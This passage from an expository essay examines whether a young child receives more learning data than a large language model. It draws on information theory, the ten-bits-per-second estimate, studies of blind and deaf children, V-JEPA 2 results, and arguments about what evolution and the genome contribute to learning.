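That reasoning could also put the count below the low row. LeCun told Fridman that he was estimating the information that had "reached the visual cortex", the part of the brain's surface that processes sight. The optic nerve does not go there directly, and according to *The restless brain* only about 10,000 bits a second arrive at the layer of the cortex that receives the signals. Over 16,000 hours that is roughly a tenth of a terabyte, several hundred times less than a typical model's training text. This figure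 is too rough to build an argument on. But anyone who rejects the count at the receptors because the eye compresses its data needs a reason to stop counting at the optic nerve, since the brain compresses the data again further along.

### What happens if the text total grows

By this calculation, a model could still overtake the child. At 2.2 megabytes a second, a child takes in about 32 terabytes a year, reaching the 60 terabytes of a typical model at about its second birthday and 100 terabytes soon after its third. By the age of four, it has taken in as many bytes as there are in 42 trillion tokens at three bytes each, or in 25 trillion tokens stored as letters. *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* mentions a dataset of 30 trillion tokens from Together AI, an American company. A model trained on all of it would be slightly behind the four-year-old at three bytes per token,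 but slightly ahead if the tokens were stored as letters.

A supporter of LeCun could choose a ten-year-old, who has received more than twice as much visual data as a four-year-old, and a critic could choose a larger collection of text. In either case, the calculation would not estimate how much data a learner needs to understand the physical world.

The practical limit LeCun has in mind is the supply of public text, but that depends on what people have written and published. Developers can also use private documents or have models generate new text. Business Today reported that LeCun, in a December 2023 post, dismissed adding more text, real or synthetic, as a temporary solution. He would presumably say the same of a model trained on 50 trillion tokens, even though it would have received more bytes than the four-year-old in his comparison.

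## Whether bytes measure what can be learned

LeCun uses bytes to measure how much a child could have learned from seeing. But a byte count measures only how much data arrived, and much visual data repeats what came a moment earlier.

### A still wall and a page of print

Suppose someone films a blank wall in high definition for a minute. *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* (2025) calculates that a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 dots, with 24 bits for the colour of each dot, takes 49.8 million bits. At 30 frames a second, the film takes 11 gigabytes. A person reading at the 250 words a minute that LeCun assumes could read about 1,250 letters in the same time, which take 1,250 bytes. The film contains about nine million times as many bytes as the text.

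The reader has still found out more than the viewer. Information theory captures this with entropy, which is the average amount of surprise in whatever comes next. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a certain event carries none and the toss of a fair coin carries one. The entropy of a source is the average over everything it might produce next:

H = Σ p log₂(1/p)

A coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has an entropy of only 0.08 bits per toss, because a guess of heads is nearly always right.

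After the first frame of the wall, a viewer can predict all the others, so they add no information. If the wall is perfectly even, 24 bits for its colour and an instruction to repeat it would reproduce the whole film. Readers can often, but not always, guess the next letter of English text. Zheng and Meister's *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* uses Claude Shannon's 1951 estimate of about one bit per letter. The page therefore contains about 1,250 bits, far more than the film.

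Redundancy is the difference between the space a message takes and its entropy. English stored at eight bits a letter is about seven-eighths redundant, and ordinary video is even more redundant. According to *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer*, high-definition video can be compressed to about 8 million bits a second, or 267,000 bits a frame, without most viewers noticing. That is less than a 180th of the original size, although some of the saving comes from throwing away detail that people don't see.

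### Four things to count

A figure for how much data a child receives could refer to any of these quantities:

- Channel capacity is the most that a connection could carry.
- Compressed size is what remains of a signal after a program has removed the redundancy.
- Task-relevant information is the part that makes a difference to what someone is trying to do.
- Retained information is what the learner still has afterwards.

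LeCun's figures mix the optic nerves' capacity with the signal they carry in practice. Zheng and Meister estimate the capacity of one optic nerve from a million fibres, each firing up to about 50 spikes a second when the stimulus is strong, and two bits per spike. This gives at most 100 million bits a second per eye, or 25 megabytes a second for both. LeCun's original 20 megabytes a second is a fair figure for that capacity, while his later two megabytes is closer to the signal that the nerves carry after the retina has compressed it.

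Engineers who build brain implants face a similar problem. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, distinguishes three quantities: how much neural activity an implant can record, how many distinct brain states a computer can identify in the recording, and how much the user can deliberately express. Adding electrodes directly increases how much the implant can record, but it may do much less to increase how much the user can express, because the user still has to decide what to say.

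### The same 16,000 hours in different units

The child's 16,000 waking hours are 57.6 million seconds. The 20 trillion training tokens of LeCun's typical language model take 100 terabytes to store as letters, but at one bit per letter their entropy is about 12.5 terabytes.

Multimodal models split both text and video into tokens. The number of tokens per second of video is a design choice that depends on how many frames the model uses and how finely it divides each one. At an illustrative 300 tokens per second, the child's first four years would make 17 billion tokens. Reaching 20 trillion would require almost 350,000 tokens per second.

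The table applies each way of counting to the child and, as nearly as possible, to the text.

| What to count | Child, per second | Child, 16,000 hours | Text, 20 trillion tokens | Who has more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed high-definition video; text as letters | 187 MB | 10,750 TB | 100 TB | Child, 107 times |
| Capacity of both optic nerves; text as letters | 25 MB | 1,440 TB | 100 TB | Child, 14 times |
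| Signal in the optic nerves; text as letters | 2 MB | 115 TB | 100 TB | About equal |
| Compressed video; text at one bit a letter | 1 MB | 58 TB | 12.5 TB | Child, 5 times |
| Tokens, at 300 a second for video | 300 tokens | 17 billion tokens | 20 trillion tokens | Model, 1,200 times |
| Behaviour at ten bits a second; text at one bit a letter | 10 bits | 72 MB | 12.5 TB | Model, 170,000 times |

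The ratio changes by a factor of almost 19 million between the first row and the last, and some rows make fairer comparisons than others. The compressed-video row compares the output of a practical program with a theoretical limit for text. A program that modeled the scene better could shrink the video further, though nobody knows by how much. The last row compares what a person can act on with everything the text contains. This is fairer than it looks, because pretraining makes the model predict every token and corrects it each time.

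The last row also leads back to the word-count argument, because its ratio of 170,000 to one is about the size of the gap between the words a talkative family's five-year-old has heard and the words in Llama 3.1's training data. The two ratios are similar because speech, at Frank's average of 1,537 words an hour, reaches a child at about two bits a second, which is not far from ten. Someone who starts from what reaches the child's eyes can therefore arrive at either of the two opposing arguments, depending on the unit they choose.

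### The dispute over ten bits a second

The ten-bit figure is Zheng and Meister's estimate of how fast people perceive, think and act. In an interview with The Transmitter, Meister described it as the number of binary decisions a person can make in a second. Measuring it requires a task with a clear criterion of success, so researchers can tell actions that matter from irrelevant variation.

Typing is their main example. An expert types 120 words a minute, or ten letters a second, and each letter of English carries about one bit, so the rate is about ten bits a second. The force of each keystroke doesn't count because it makes no difference to the text. Experts depend on English being predictable, and they slow down sharply when typing random letters. Most people type English much more slowly than experts do. The New York Times (2024) gives an average of 51 words a minute, which is about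 four bits a second.

Slow fingers might explain the result, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate taking in information from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 4.3×10¹⁹ arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. A record holder inspected it in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 12 bits a second. A memory champion learned 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, or five bits a second, and another memorised the order of a pack of cards at 18 bits a second.

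Some activities in their survey exceed 10 bits a second, with 39 for speech, 28 to 45 for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects. Ten is therefore an order-of-magnitude estimate, and using 50 instead would raise the child's total from 72 to 360 megabytes. The measurements also come mostly from skilled adults, so applying them to a toddler is a guess.

In response to the obvious objection that people learn a great deal from images they never consciously notice, Zheng and Meister argue that this learning takes few bits to describe. They point to an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, and parts of their visual cortex rewired as a result. The kittens could tilt their heads, so they saw lines within about 20 degrees of vertical, a range of 40 degrees instead of the usual 180. Learning that restriction perfectly takes log₂(180/40), or about two bits. Other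 regularities of natural images, such as the spread of colours, take similarly few bits to describe. They are also roughly the same across the whole field of view, so the brain doesn't have to learn them separately for each part. Zheng and Meister note that convolutional networks reduce what they have to learn in the same way, citing LeCun's own work from 1998.

This is a good answer for edges and colours. It is less convincing for the knowledge LeCun has in mind, such as how cloth folds or what a cup does when knocked off a table. We can infer little about how many bits that knowledge takes from the two bits for a kitten's stripes. Zheng and Meister say that no one has convincingly proposed how unconscious stimuli could get around the ten-bit limit, but the lack of a proposal is weaker evidence than a measurement.

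The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected on different grounds. He told The New York Times that the estimate leaves out the unconscious control of the body, although he accepted it for conscious tasks. In 2025 he and Andrew Pruszynski published a reply in *Nature Neuroscience*, "The brain works at more than 10 bits per second". In *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, Cook (2026) cites their reply as an example of resistance to the low figure, but he accepts the figure and builds on the contrast between fast senses and slow thought.

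Jiang's Rubik's cube example shows what the two sides are counting. A skilled solver chooses which face to turn from a few possibilities, and makes only a few such choices a second. Turning the face then requires precise control of the fingers, grip and joints, with constant corrections from touch and sight. This control adds nothing to the ten bits because it only carries out the choice. Jiang also notes that existing measurements don't settle whether the brain has a faster stream of plans that never shows in behaviour.

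Even on a narrow definition, the rate may not be fixed. In *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, Lam and Zénon (2021) argue that the brain can encode the predictable part of its input using almost no resources, so only the unpredictable part should count as information processing. They found that the rate measured this way rose with task difficulty.

Zheng and Meister leave out skills such as keeping one's balance and catching a ball. These are exactly the kind of knowledge that LeCun thinks text cannot supply, so 72 megabytes is probably too low a total for what a child gets from the world. But rejecting the ten-bit figure does not justify returning to 115 terabytes, because learning requires a lasting change, and a signal can steady someone's hand for a moment without leaving one.

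### How much a language takes to store

*Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) estimates the size of that lasting change for language. For each part of English, the paper takes a learner's uncertainty before learning it and subtracts the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The results for an average adult, in bits, are as follows.

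| Part of the language | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 750 | 375 to 1,500 |
| Sound sequences of words | 400,000 | 200,000 to 640,000 |
| Meanings of words | 12 million | 554,000 to 40 million |
| How common each word is | 80,000 | 40,000 to 120,000 |
| Grammar | 697 | 134 to 1,394 |
| Total | 12.5 million | 0.8 million to 40.8 million |

Nearly all of the total comes from word meanings, which are the hardest part to estimate. Mollica and Piantadosi assumed that an adult knows about 40,000 words and idioms. They treated each meaning as a small region in a 300-dimensional space, and used distances between words in a dictionary database to estimate that a meaning takes about one bit per dimension, or about 300 bits a word. Their lower figure assumes that people are born with all 40,000 concepts and only have to learn which word goes with which. There is no accepted theory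 of how people represent meaning, so the 300-dimensional space is more a convenient model than a finding. The total also leaves out several kinds of knowledge, such as how to judge what a speaker is implying.

Mollica and Piantadosi calculated their surprisingly small figure for grammar by counting the ways to group the words in a sentence. "Bill met John" has two possible groupings, so identifying the right one takes one bit. An 11-word sentence has 16,796 possible groupings, so it takes 14 bits. They added up the bits for 111 textbook sentences chosen to cover the main constructions of English, assuming that the sentences had almost no structure in common.

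These numbers allow a rough check on the word-count argument. At Frank's average rate, an 18-year-old would have heard about 121 million words. At five letters a word and one bit a letter, that is about 76 megabytes, or roughly 50 times the 1.5 megabytes needed to store the language. The quantity of speech looks sufficient by this estimate, but speech may not contain the right information, since a child may learn what "accordion" means mainly by seeing one.

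The number of bits needed to specify a grammar is a poor guide to how hard that grammar is to find. A learner who needs 697 bits has to pick one grammar out of about 10²¹⁰. Chomsky could accept that 697 bits is a small amount and still argue that children need an inborn bias to pick the right one. Mollica and Piantadosi instead think that if any knowledge specific to language is inborn, it most likely helps with word meanings, where there is far more to learn.

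Estimates of everything a person remembers are larger but still far below the byte counts. Mollica and Piantadosi cite Thomas Landauer's 1986 estimate that the working capacity of human memory is about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. That is roughly a millionth of the 115 terabytes that reach a four-year-old through the optic nerves. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who absorbed ten bits a second, day and night, for a hundred years would accumulate less than four gigabytes. They put the upper limit on the brain's storage at about 50 terabytes, based on 10¹⁴ connections between neurons at five bits each (the exact product is 62.5 terabytes). On that estimate, a brain could not hold a full recording of its first four years of vision even if it stored nothing else.

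### Why redundant data might teach more

LeCun accepts that what children see is highly redundant, and he does not claim that they remember all of it. He can answer that self-supervised learning depends on redundancy, because a learner can predict missing parts of the data only if the parts it has seen contain clues to them. For example, a film of random static has very high entropy and cannot be compressed, but watching it would never make anyone better at predicting it.

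When a ball rolls behind a sofa and comes out on the other side, the second half of the scene is largely redundant to someone who knows that objects continue to exist when they are out of sight. A baby who doesn't know this is surprised by the ball's return, which corrects the baby's expectation without anyone explaining or labelling it. The baby will see thousands of similar scenes that differ in colour and lighting but follow the same rule, and this repetition helps to separate the rule from the incidental details. Writers seldom mention that the ball still exists behind the sofa, because their readers already know. As Browning and LeCun argued, this shared knowledge allows language to be so brief. The density of text might therefore make it a poor source for learning physics.

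A trillion tosses of a fair coin have an entropy of a trillion bits, about the same as a trillion letters of English, yet the tosses contain nothing to learn. Information theorists have other measures, such as predictive information, which is how much a sequence's past helps to predict its future. Coin tosses have none, and a blank wall has hardly any, because there is only one colour to know. According to *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, processes with more predictive information take more data to learn. A related quantity is how much a reader must remember about earlier words to predict later ones accurately. *Estimating Predictive Rate–Distortion Curves via Neural Variational Inference* treats this as a separate aspect of a language's complexity from its entropy.

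LeCun could be right that a child can learn more from redundant video than a model can from the same number of bytes of text. But this defence gives up the assumption that a byte of vision and a byte of text are comparable, and without that assumption we can't use the totals to determine who has more to learn from. A second hour of looking at a blank wall doubles the bytes but teaches the child nothing. Text is also about seven-eighths redundant, and language models learn by exploiting that redundancy. The two sources differ in what their predictable patterns are about. Measuring that difference would require estimating the predictive information in what a child sees, which is much harder than calculating the total bytes.

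### A model with a million hours of video

A more direct test is to give a model a large amount of video and see what it learns. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025 while LeCun was still at the company, follows the design he favours for learning from video. The training procedure hides parts of a clip and has the model predict an abstract description of them rather than their pixels. *World Models* (2026) explains that this lets the model concentrate on what is predictable and relevant without reconstructing every detail. For example, the model does not have to predict the position of each leaf on a tree in the wind.

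V-JEPA 2 trained on more than a million hours of internet video, over 60 times as long as LeCun's four-year-old has been awake. The model's lead in bytes depends on the video's resolution, but at two megabytes a second it would have received more than 7,000 terabytes.

The model did learn something from this training. According to *World Models*, it scored 77.3% on Something-Something v2, a test of recognising movements in short clips of people handling objects. On Epic-Kitchens-100, which uses videos of people cooking, it had to predict what the person would do next, and its five best guesses included the right action about 40% of the time. The developers then trained a version of the model on 62 hours of unlabelled video of robots handling objects. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports that this version could plan how a robot arm should grasp and move things in new surroundings if someone supplied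 the intermediate goals. Byrnes similarly described a teenager learning to drive as long general training followed by a short course in a particular skill, though moving objects on a table is much easier than driving.

Results were worse on tests of basic physics. *IntPhys 2* (2025), also from Meta, introduced a test based on experiments in which psychologists show a baby an event that breaks a physical rule and check whether the baby seems surprised. Models must distinguish possible from impossible events in computer-generated scenes, using four principles: objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their properties, move along continuous paths and don't pass through one another. Of the several leading models tested at the time, most scored around 50%, about what guessing would achieve, while people were almost always right.

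That result describes leading models as a group in the summer of 2025. It does not establish what V-JEPA 2 in particular had learned, and newer models may do better. The scenes are also artificial, which may disadvantage models trained on ordinary footage, although people handled them easily. Even so, the researchers who designed the test concluded that progress would need better architectures and training methods, though their company already had a model trained on a million hours of video.

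According to LeCun, most ten-month-olds know that unsupported objects fall. At 11 waking hours a day, a ten-month-old has had about 3,300 hours of vision, or a three-hundredth of V-JEPA 2's training video. If babies learn this from what they see, they learn it from very little footage by the standards of current video models. This comparison has the same form as the word-count argument, with hours of video in place of words, and it no longer counts against text.

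The kind of video may explain part of the difference. Internet clips jump from scene to scene and show other people's actions, while a baby watches one continuous world and can push things to see what happens. Researchers have begun to test the first part of that explanation with video from cameras worn on children's heads. LeCun would also say the right training method is still missing, which fits the evidence from physics tests well. But if a model can receive 60 times a child's hours of video and still need a better method, the child's 115 terabytes cannot explain the child's understanding of the world.

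## What blind and deaf people show

A child born blind receives none of the visual data that LeCun counts. At the rate he gave in Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, one byte a second per optic nerve fibre, the child misses about 115 terabytes by the age of four. If children's understanding of the world came from those data, people born blind should understand much less of it than sighted people do.

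Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, raised this objection in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026). He estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, or tens to hundreds of billions of tokens if sensory data is included. Blind and deaf people miss part of that sensory data, he argues, "but still have the same general intelligence as everyone else". He infers that the billions of sensory tokens "are not really the thing making humans smart".

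Patel is answering people who say that a child needs so few words because its senses have already taught it about the world. He is not defending text-only models, which he thinks need far too much data. If he is right, the evidence from blindness weakens LeCun's argument but strengthens the word-count argument, because it removes the most obvious explanation for how a child learns from so few words.

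### Learning to talk without sight

Landau and Gleitman (1984), in *The Meaning of Vision-Related Terms To A Blind Child*, report on three children born blind, whom they followed from about 18 months to five years old. The children often did not know what was going on around them and found conversations extremely confusing. Until about the age of three, they often behaved in ways that others might call autistic. Yet after a mild initial delay, their speech developed at a normal rate and with a normal structure.

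A child might still repeat words without understanding them. Psychologists use the term verbalism for using words without sensory experience of what they refer to. *Verbal definitions of familiar objects in blind children* (2012) describes a long dispute over whether blind children are more prone to it. Landau and Gleitman tested what one three-year-old blind girl meant by "look" by giving her instructions and comparing her responses with those of four blindfolded sighted children of the same age.

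When told to touch a table, the children usually tapped or banged it. When told to look at it, the sighted children turned their covered eyes towards it, even if the instruction was to look with their hands. The blind girl kept her head still and ran her hands all over the table. If the experimenters told her to touch the table but not look at it, she banged it. When they then said she could look, she explored its surfaces. She had learned that looking means examining something with one's main sense, which in her case was touch.

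She also knew that other people look at things differently than she did. When asked to let her mother touch an object, she put it in her mother's hand, but when asked to let her mother see it, she usually held it up at a distance. She turned round to show the back of her trousers. When told to keep her mother from seeing an object, she put her body in the way.

Landau and Gleitman looked for the source of this knowledge in 15 hours of video of the girl with her mother, recorded before the girl used these verbs freely. As they expected, the mother said "look" when an object was within the girl's reach, but she used nearly all the common verbs that way, including "play" and "put". The structure of the mother's sentences was more informative. Among the common verbs, only "look" and "see" introduced a whole clause, as in "Let's see if Granny's home", while "give" and "put" came with an object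 and a place or person for it to go to. Together with what was close at hand, these patterns were enough to tell all the common verbs apart. The analysis shows that ordinary speech contains information about seeing that a blind child could use, though it does not prove that the girl used it.

Only one blind child took these tests, so the results don't show how typical she was. However, in *Learning Language Outside the Box*, from the Association for Psychological Science, Landau describes blind children reaching up with their hands when told to "look up". One child is enough to show that a person can learn a good deal about seeing without ever having seen.

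The blind children's normal progress also limits how much of the data gap sight could explain. If sight reduces the number of words a child needs, they should have needed more. Landau and Gleitman did not report how many words the three children heard, but any child can hear only so many. At Frank's average rate, a five-year-old has heard about 34 million words. Hearing ten times as many would take about 260 words a minute, without a pause, for 12 hours every day. Sight can therefore account for at most one of the more than five orders of magnitude between a five-year-old's data and Llama 3.1's.

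### What blind adults know about appearances

*Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, a review, reports that people born blind acquire concepts very similar to those of sighted people, including concepts of things people usually learn about by sight. They may also understand grammatically difficult sentences better than sighted people do. One possible reason is that the part of the brain that normally processes sight responds to language in blind people. Another is that they rely more on words because they can't see clues to what a speaker means.

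Tests of finer detail do find differences. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables accurately, though a few could not. But when asked to sort the same foods into groups, they did not use colour. They must have learned the colours through language, directly or by inference, because nothing about the feel, smell or taste of a lemon indicates that it is yellow. A fact learned this way may play little part in how someone thinks about lemons.

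In the other study, Kim and colleagues asked blind and sighted people to categorise animals by size, height, shape, texture and colour. The two groups' answers were broadly similar, with some notable disagreements. Both groups judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows. This may be because people often mention how big elephants are but seldom compare a bear with a cow.

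Birds show a similar pattern. In *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, adults judged how similar pairs of things were, such as a crow and a dove or a swamp and a bay. Blind and sighted people differed more about animals than about places, and most of all about birds, which the blind participants tended to rate as more alike. Sighted people in industrial societies rely heavily on appearance for such judgements. Experts, and people who live closer to nature, rely more on animals' behaviour and habitat, so sight is not the only good basis for telling birds apart. Despite these differences, the blind participants' brains had specialised areas for thinking about living things, as sighted people's do.

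Blind people seem to learn from handling objects much of what sight would have taught them. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind and sighted people expressed word meanings through silent gestures. Blind participants produced gestures less often than sighted ones for animals and for objects too large or awkward to handle, but just as often for objects that people pick up and use. Both groups might mime peeling a banana, but sighted participants were more likely to add its shape or the action of eating it. When participants listed the features of animals in words, the blind group named fewer perceptible features.

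These gaps support Browning and LeCun's point that language leaves things out, but they are poor support for LeCun's larger conclusion. Someone who thinks cows are as big as bears is missing a fact about bears but can still know that a large animal needs a wide door. However, most of these studies test knowledge of words and categories, so Patel's claim about general intelligence goes beyond what they show.

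### Deafness and missing language

Patel treats blind and deaf people together, but deafness takes away much less sensory data than blindness does. Uncompressed CD-quality stereo sound takes about 176,000 bytes a second, or ten terabytes over a four-year-old's 16,000 waking hours. A deaf child who can see still receives all of LeCun's visual data, but can be deprived of language.

Children can learn a language without hearing. Sign languages such as American Sign Language have their own vocabularies and grammars, and deaf children whose parents sign to them from birth learn one at about the age when hearing children learn to speak. But most deaf children have hearing parents who do not already sign, and some spend their early years without any language they can perceive. Children who first get full access to a language late in childhood often have lasting difficulty with grammar.

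By the age of four, an average hearing child has heard about 27 million words, which come to about 17 megabytes at one bit a letter, compared with 115 terabytes of visual data. A blind child who hears speech can learn a language normally without the visual data. But a deaf child who can see and has no language for years may never fully recover from missing it, though isolation and poor schooling may also contribute to the harm. Still, the size of a source in bytes is a bad guide to how much a child depends on it.

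Landau and Gleitman describe earlier research on deaf children whose hearing parents had not exposed them to sign language. The children made up their own systems of gestures, which developed in ways that mirrored the normal course and timing of language learning. Landau and Gleitman take this, together with the blind children's progress, as evidence that children start with a basic framework for language. But an invented system of gestures falls far short of a full language, and inventing one early does not protect a child from the later effects of having no one to learn from.

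This makes Patel's other claim about deafness less convincing. He says that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading develop general intelligence from far fewer than 200 million tokens of language, but he gives no count. He may be right that they take in less, because a person has to be watching to pick up other people's signed conversations. But a child in a signing family sees a great deal of signing, and a teenager who reads for an hour a day at 250 words a minute will read 55 million words in ten years. The deaf children who clearly get very little language in their early years are the ones who suffer for it. A lower total would not change Patel's argument much anyway, because halving the number of tokens deaf people need would only double a ratio between models and people that he already puts at close to a million.

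### What a blind child still has

LeCun replied to the objection about blindness in January, according to Pure Signal's *Frontier AI Daily Digest* (2026), by saying that intelligence relies on several senses, including touch and proprioception, the sense of where one's body is and how it is moving. He also said that people can live without sight and hearing but not without the others. The digest's account is brief and second-hand. The claim is too broad, since many people live without a sense of smell, and being able to live without a sense is different from being able to think without it. But he is right that a blind child has other ways to learn about objects and space.

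The number of bytes those senses supply is much less certain than the figure for sight. In the 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun said that touch has "a similar bandwidth" to vision and hearing "a little less". If so, a blind four-year-old would have received almost 230 terabytes, more than twice the largest text total LeCun has used. He gave no source for either comparison, and the figure for hearing looks far too high, since even uncompressed sound comes to only ten terabytes. The forum post that adds up all of an adult's senses puts vision at 96% of the total. If the same proportion holds for the child, whose vision supplies 115 terabytes, the other senses supply about five terabytes, or a twentieth of that text total.

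LeCun could defend his byte count by relying on touch, but he would need a measurement of touch as careful as Koch and colleagues' measurement of the retina. If the lower total is right, blind children learn how the physical world works from far fewer bytes than a language model receives.

Part of the child's advantage may come from its ability to act. LeCun told Fridman that babies learn "mostly by observation, really not even through interaction", because in the first few months they have little influence on the world. A blind baby cannot observe in the way he means, and has to learn much more by handling things and moving around. *Spatial knowledge in a young blind child* describes a blind child who walked along certain paths between objects in an unfamiliar layout, and could then go efficiently from one object to another by routes she had never taken. Remembering the paths would not have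 been enough, so she must have worked out where the objects were in relation to one another.

What people learn by touch can later help them see. *When the Blind Can Suddenly See* (Ross, 2011) describes a study of young patients who had been blind from birth until surgeons gave them sight. In the first day or two, they could not match what they saw with what they had felt, but a week later they could. At two megabytes a second, a week of waking vision is about half a terabyte, so connecting sight to touch took less than 1% of the visual data that a sighted child receives by the age of four.

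People who can neither see nor hear would be a harder test. The most famous example is Helen Keller, who learned to speak despite being deafblind. Godwin's *Once More, with Feeling* discusses her own account, in which she came to know the world through touch, vibration and smell, and associated every object with how it felt. But she lost her sight and hearing at a year and a half, according to an article from McGill University. By then she had been awake for about 6,000 hours and, at two megabytes a second, had received some 43 terabytes through her eyes. So although her case is good evidence that a person can go on to learn a language by touch, it is weaker evidence about what a mind can do without ever having seen.

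The children born blind show that a learner can understand the world without sight. But all of them could touch things and move about, so whether a learner needs some direct contact with the world remains an open question. While the blind girl was learning what "look" meant, she usually had something in her hands or within reach when her mother spoke. A text-only model has only the sentences, so we have to test the models themselves to find out how much sentences can teach without anything to touch.

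## Whether evolution or brain size explains the gap

The comparisons so far count only what a child takes in after birth. But hundreds of millions of years of evolution shaped a newborn's brain, while a language model starts as random numbers. If evolution built in some of what a child would otherwise have to learn, comparing the words of one lifetime with a model's training text leaves out part of what the child draws on. A brain also has many more connections than a model has parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), and larger models learn more from the same text. Either difference could in principle explain why a child needs so few words.

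### What a newborn inherits

In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Zador (2019) argues that most animal behaviour comes from wiring specified by the genome, not from clever learning. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrows typical of their own. This is a problem for LeCun's argument as well as the word-count argument, because a colt a few hours old has received very little data through its eyes.

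Zador describes evolution as an outer loop that runs over generations and favors whatever leaves more offspring, and learning as an inner loop that runs within one animal's life. An artificial network's usual training has to do the work of both, so he suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name for it as "supervised learning". On this view, a model's trillions of tokens should be compared with the experience of all the child's ancestors plus the child's own, so the small number of words a child hears does not show that the model learns badly.

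Zador admits that humans are an outlier, since we spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal. The size of the genome also limits how much evolution can hand down. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and each is one of four chemical letters and so carries two bits, for a total of about 750 megabytes. (Patel's essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast gives three gigabytes, which counts a whole byte for each letter.) Patel puts the leading models at roughly 5 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would take up nearly 7,000 times as much space as the genome.

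The genome is far too small to list the brain's connections. Zador estimates that the brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections. Identifying the neuron at the far end of each connection takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits, so a full list would need 3.7×10¹⁵ bits, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain instead of a wiring diagram, and much of it serves other purposes, such as keeping cells alive.

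The genome is too small to give a newborn anything like a trained language model, but it could hold more modest inborn knowledge. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that the whole of English grammar takes 697 bits, which would fit in 88 bytes, and a bias towards structural rules of the sort Chomsky proposes might take even less. The genome's size is therefore compatible with Chomsky's proposal, but it does count against the claim that evolution's "pretraining" stored the same sort of thing as a model's, because a model's weights hold millions of particular facts that no ancestor could have known.

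### A way of learning instead of stored knowledge

Patel thinks that evolution found good settings for learning and good goals to learn towards, and that the brain acquires the equivalent of trained weights after birth. The idea about goals comes partly from Adam Marblestone, a former Google DeepMind neuroscience researcher. In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, a December 2025 conversation with Patel, he said that AI researchers have neglected the loss function, the formula for the error that training tries to reduce. Language models have one simple loss function in pretraining, based on predicting the next token. Marblestone suspects that evolution built many, for different parts of the brain and different ages, which together amount to a curriculum.

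He draws on a theory by Byrnes, which divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers. The steering part comes with crude detectors and reflexes, such as flinching when something small and dark skitters towards you. Another group of neurons learns to predict the flinch from what the learning part knows about the world, and soon the word "spider" is enough to trigger it. Only the detector had to evolve, but the learned response extends to books about spiders and rooms that might contain one. Patel points out that such goals need little space, since a thousand of them, at one line of computer code each, would still make a short program.

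For language, Marblestone mentions inborn mechanisms that make infants attend to faces and eye contact. These might lead a child to the speech that is easiest to learn from, whereas a model has to predict every token of its corpus, useful or not. He also cites surveys of cell types in the mouse brain, which found far more unusual varieties in the steering regions than in the cortex, the main learning region. That would make sense if most of the detail in the genome concerns steering. But the evidence is indirect, and he calls the whole idea a hunch. Nobody has yet built a network with such goals and shown that it learns a language from as few words as a child does.

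### How far a small genome can help

Zador and his colleagues have tested a different possibility, that a small genome could pass on abilities directly. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi et al., 2024), they used a small network as the "genome" of a larger one. Given the labels of any two neurons in the large network, the small one outputs the strength of the connection between them. They trained the large network briefly on a task, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights, and used its output as the large network's new starting weights. They repeated this cycle hundreds of times.

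A network for recognising handwritten digits had 636,010 parameters. A genome 322 times smaller gave it 94% accuracy before the network itself had trained on any examples, compared with 10% for guessing and 98% after ordinary training. For small colour photographs, a 92-fold compression gave 76%, compared with 89% after full training. In the video game BeamRider, the untrained network still played well when the genome was about 3,500 times smaller than the network. The human genome would have to compress the brain's wiring much further, but these experiments show that a short set of rules can specify a working ability.

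The photograph network with inherited weights began at a higher level than a network with random weights, then improved along the same curve. The researchers were surprised that the inherited weights didn't make it learn faster. Such an inheritance saves only a fixed amount of early training. It could help explain a newborn's abilities, but not why a ten-year-old picks up new words so easily.

Results on new tasks were mixed. Weights inherited for recognising digits slightly slowed learning to recognise clothes, as though the network had to unlearn the digits first. Weights inherited for recognising photographs cut the training needed for house numbers from about 20 passes through the data to one. Copying the full network directly worked equally well. The benefit came from the early layers, which detect features that many images share. All of these tasks used images or simulated movement,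 so they don't show whether a genome could help in the same way with sentences.

### Why trained models still need so much practice

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, thinks it is wrong to compare pretraining with a child's lifetime. In February 2026 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that pretraining lies somewhere between human evolution and human learning. He said that models begin with random weights, whereas a brain begins with its regions already connected to particular inputs and outputs. He accepts that the difference in sample efficiency is real and calls it a puzzle, but thinks it probably doesn't matter. He added that a trained model learns very well from its context, the text it can consult while answering, which may run to a million tokens.

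Patel asked why companies build practice environments to teach models to use individual office programs. If pretraining plays the role of evolution, he argued, the finished model ought to learn these programs on the job. Amodei replied that the aim is to provide enough variety for the model to generalise, not to cover every skill. He had seen this happen with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on a broad sample of the web. Given a list of house sizes and prices, GPT-2 could roughly continue the pattern, although that list was not in its training data.

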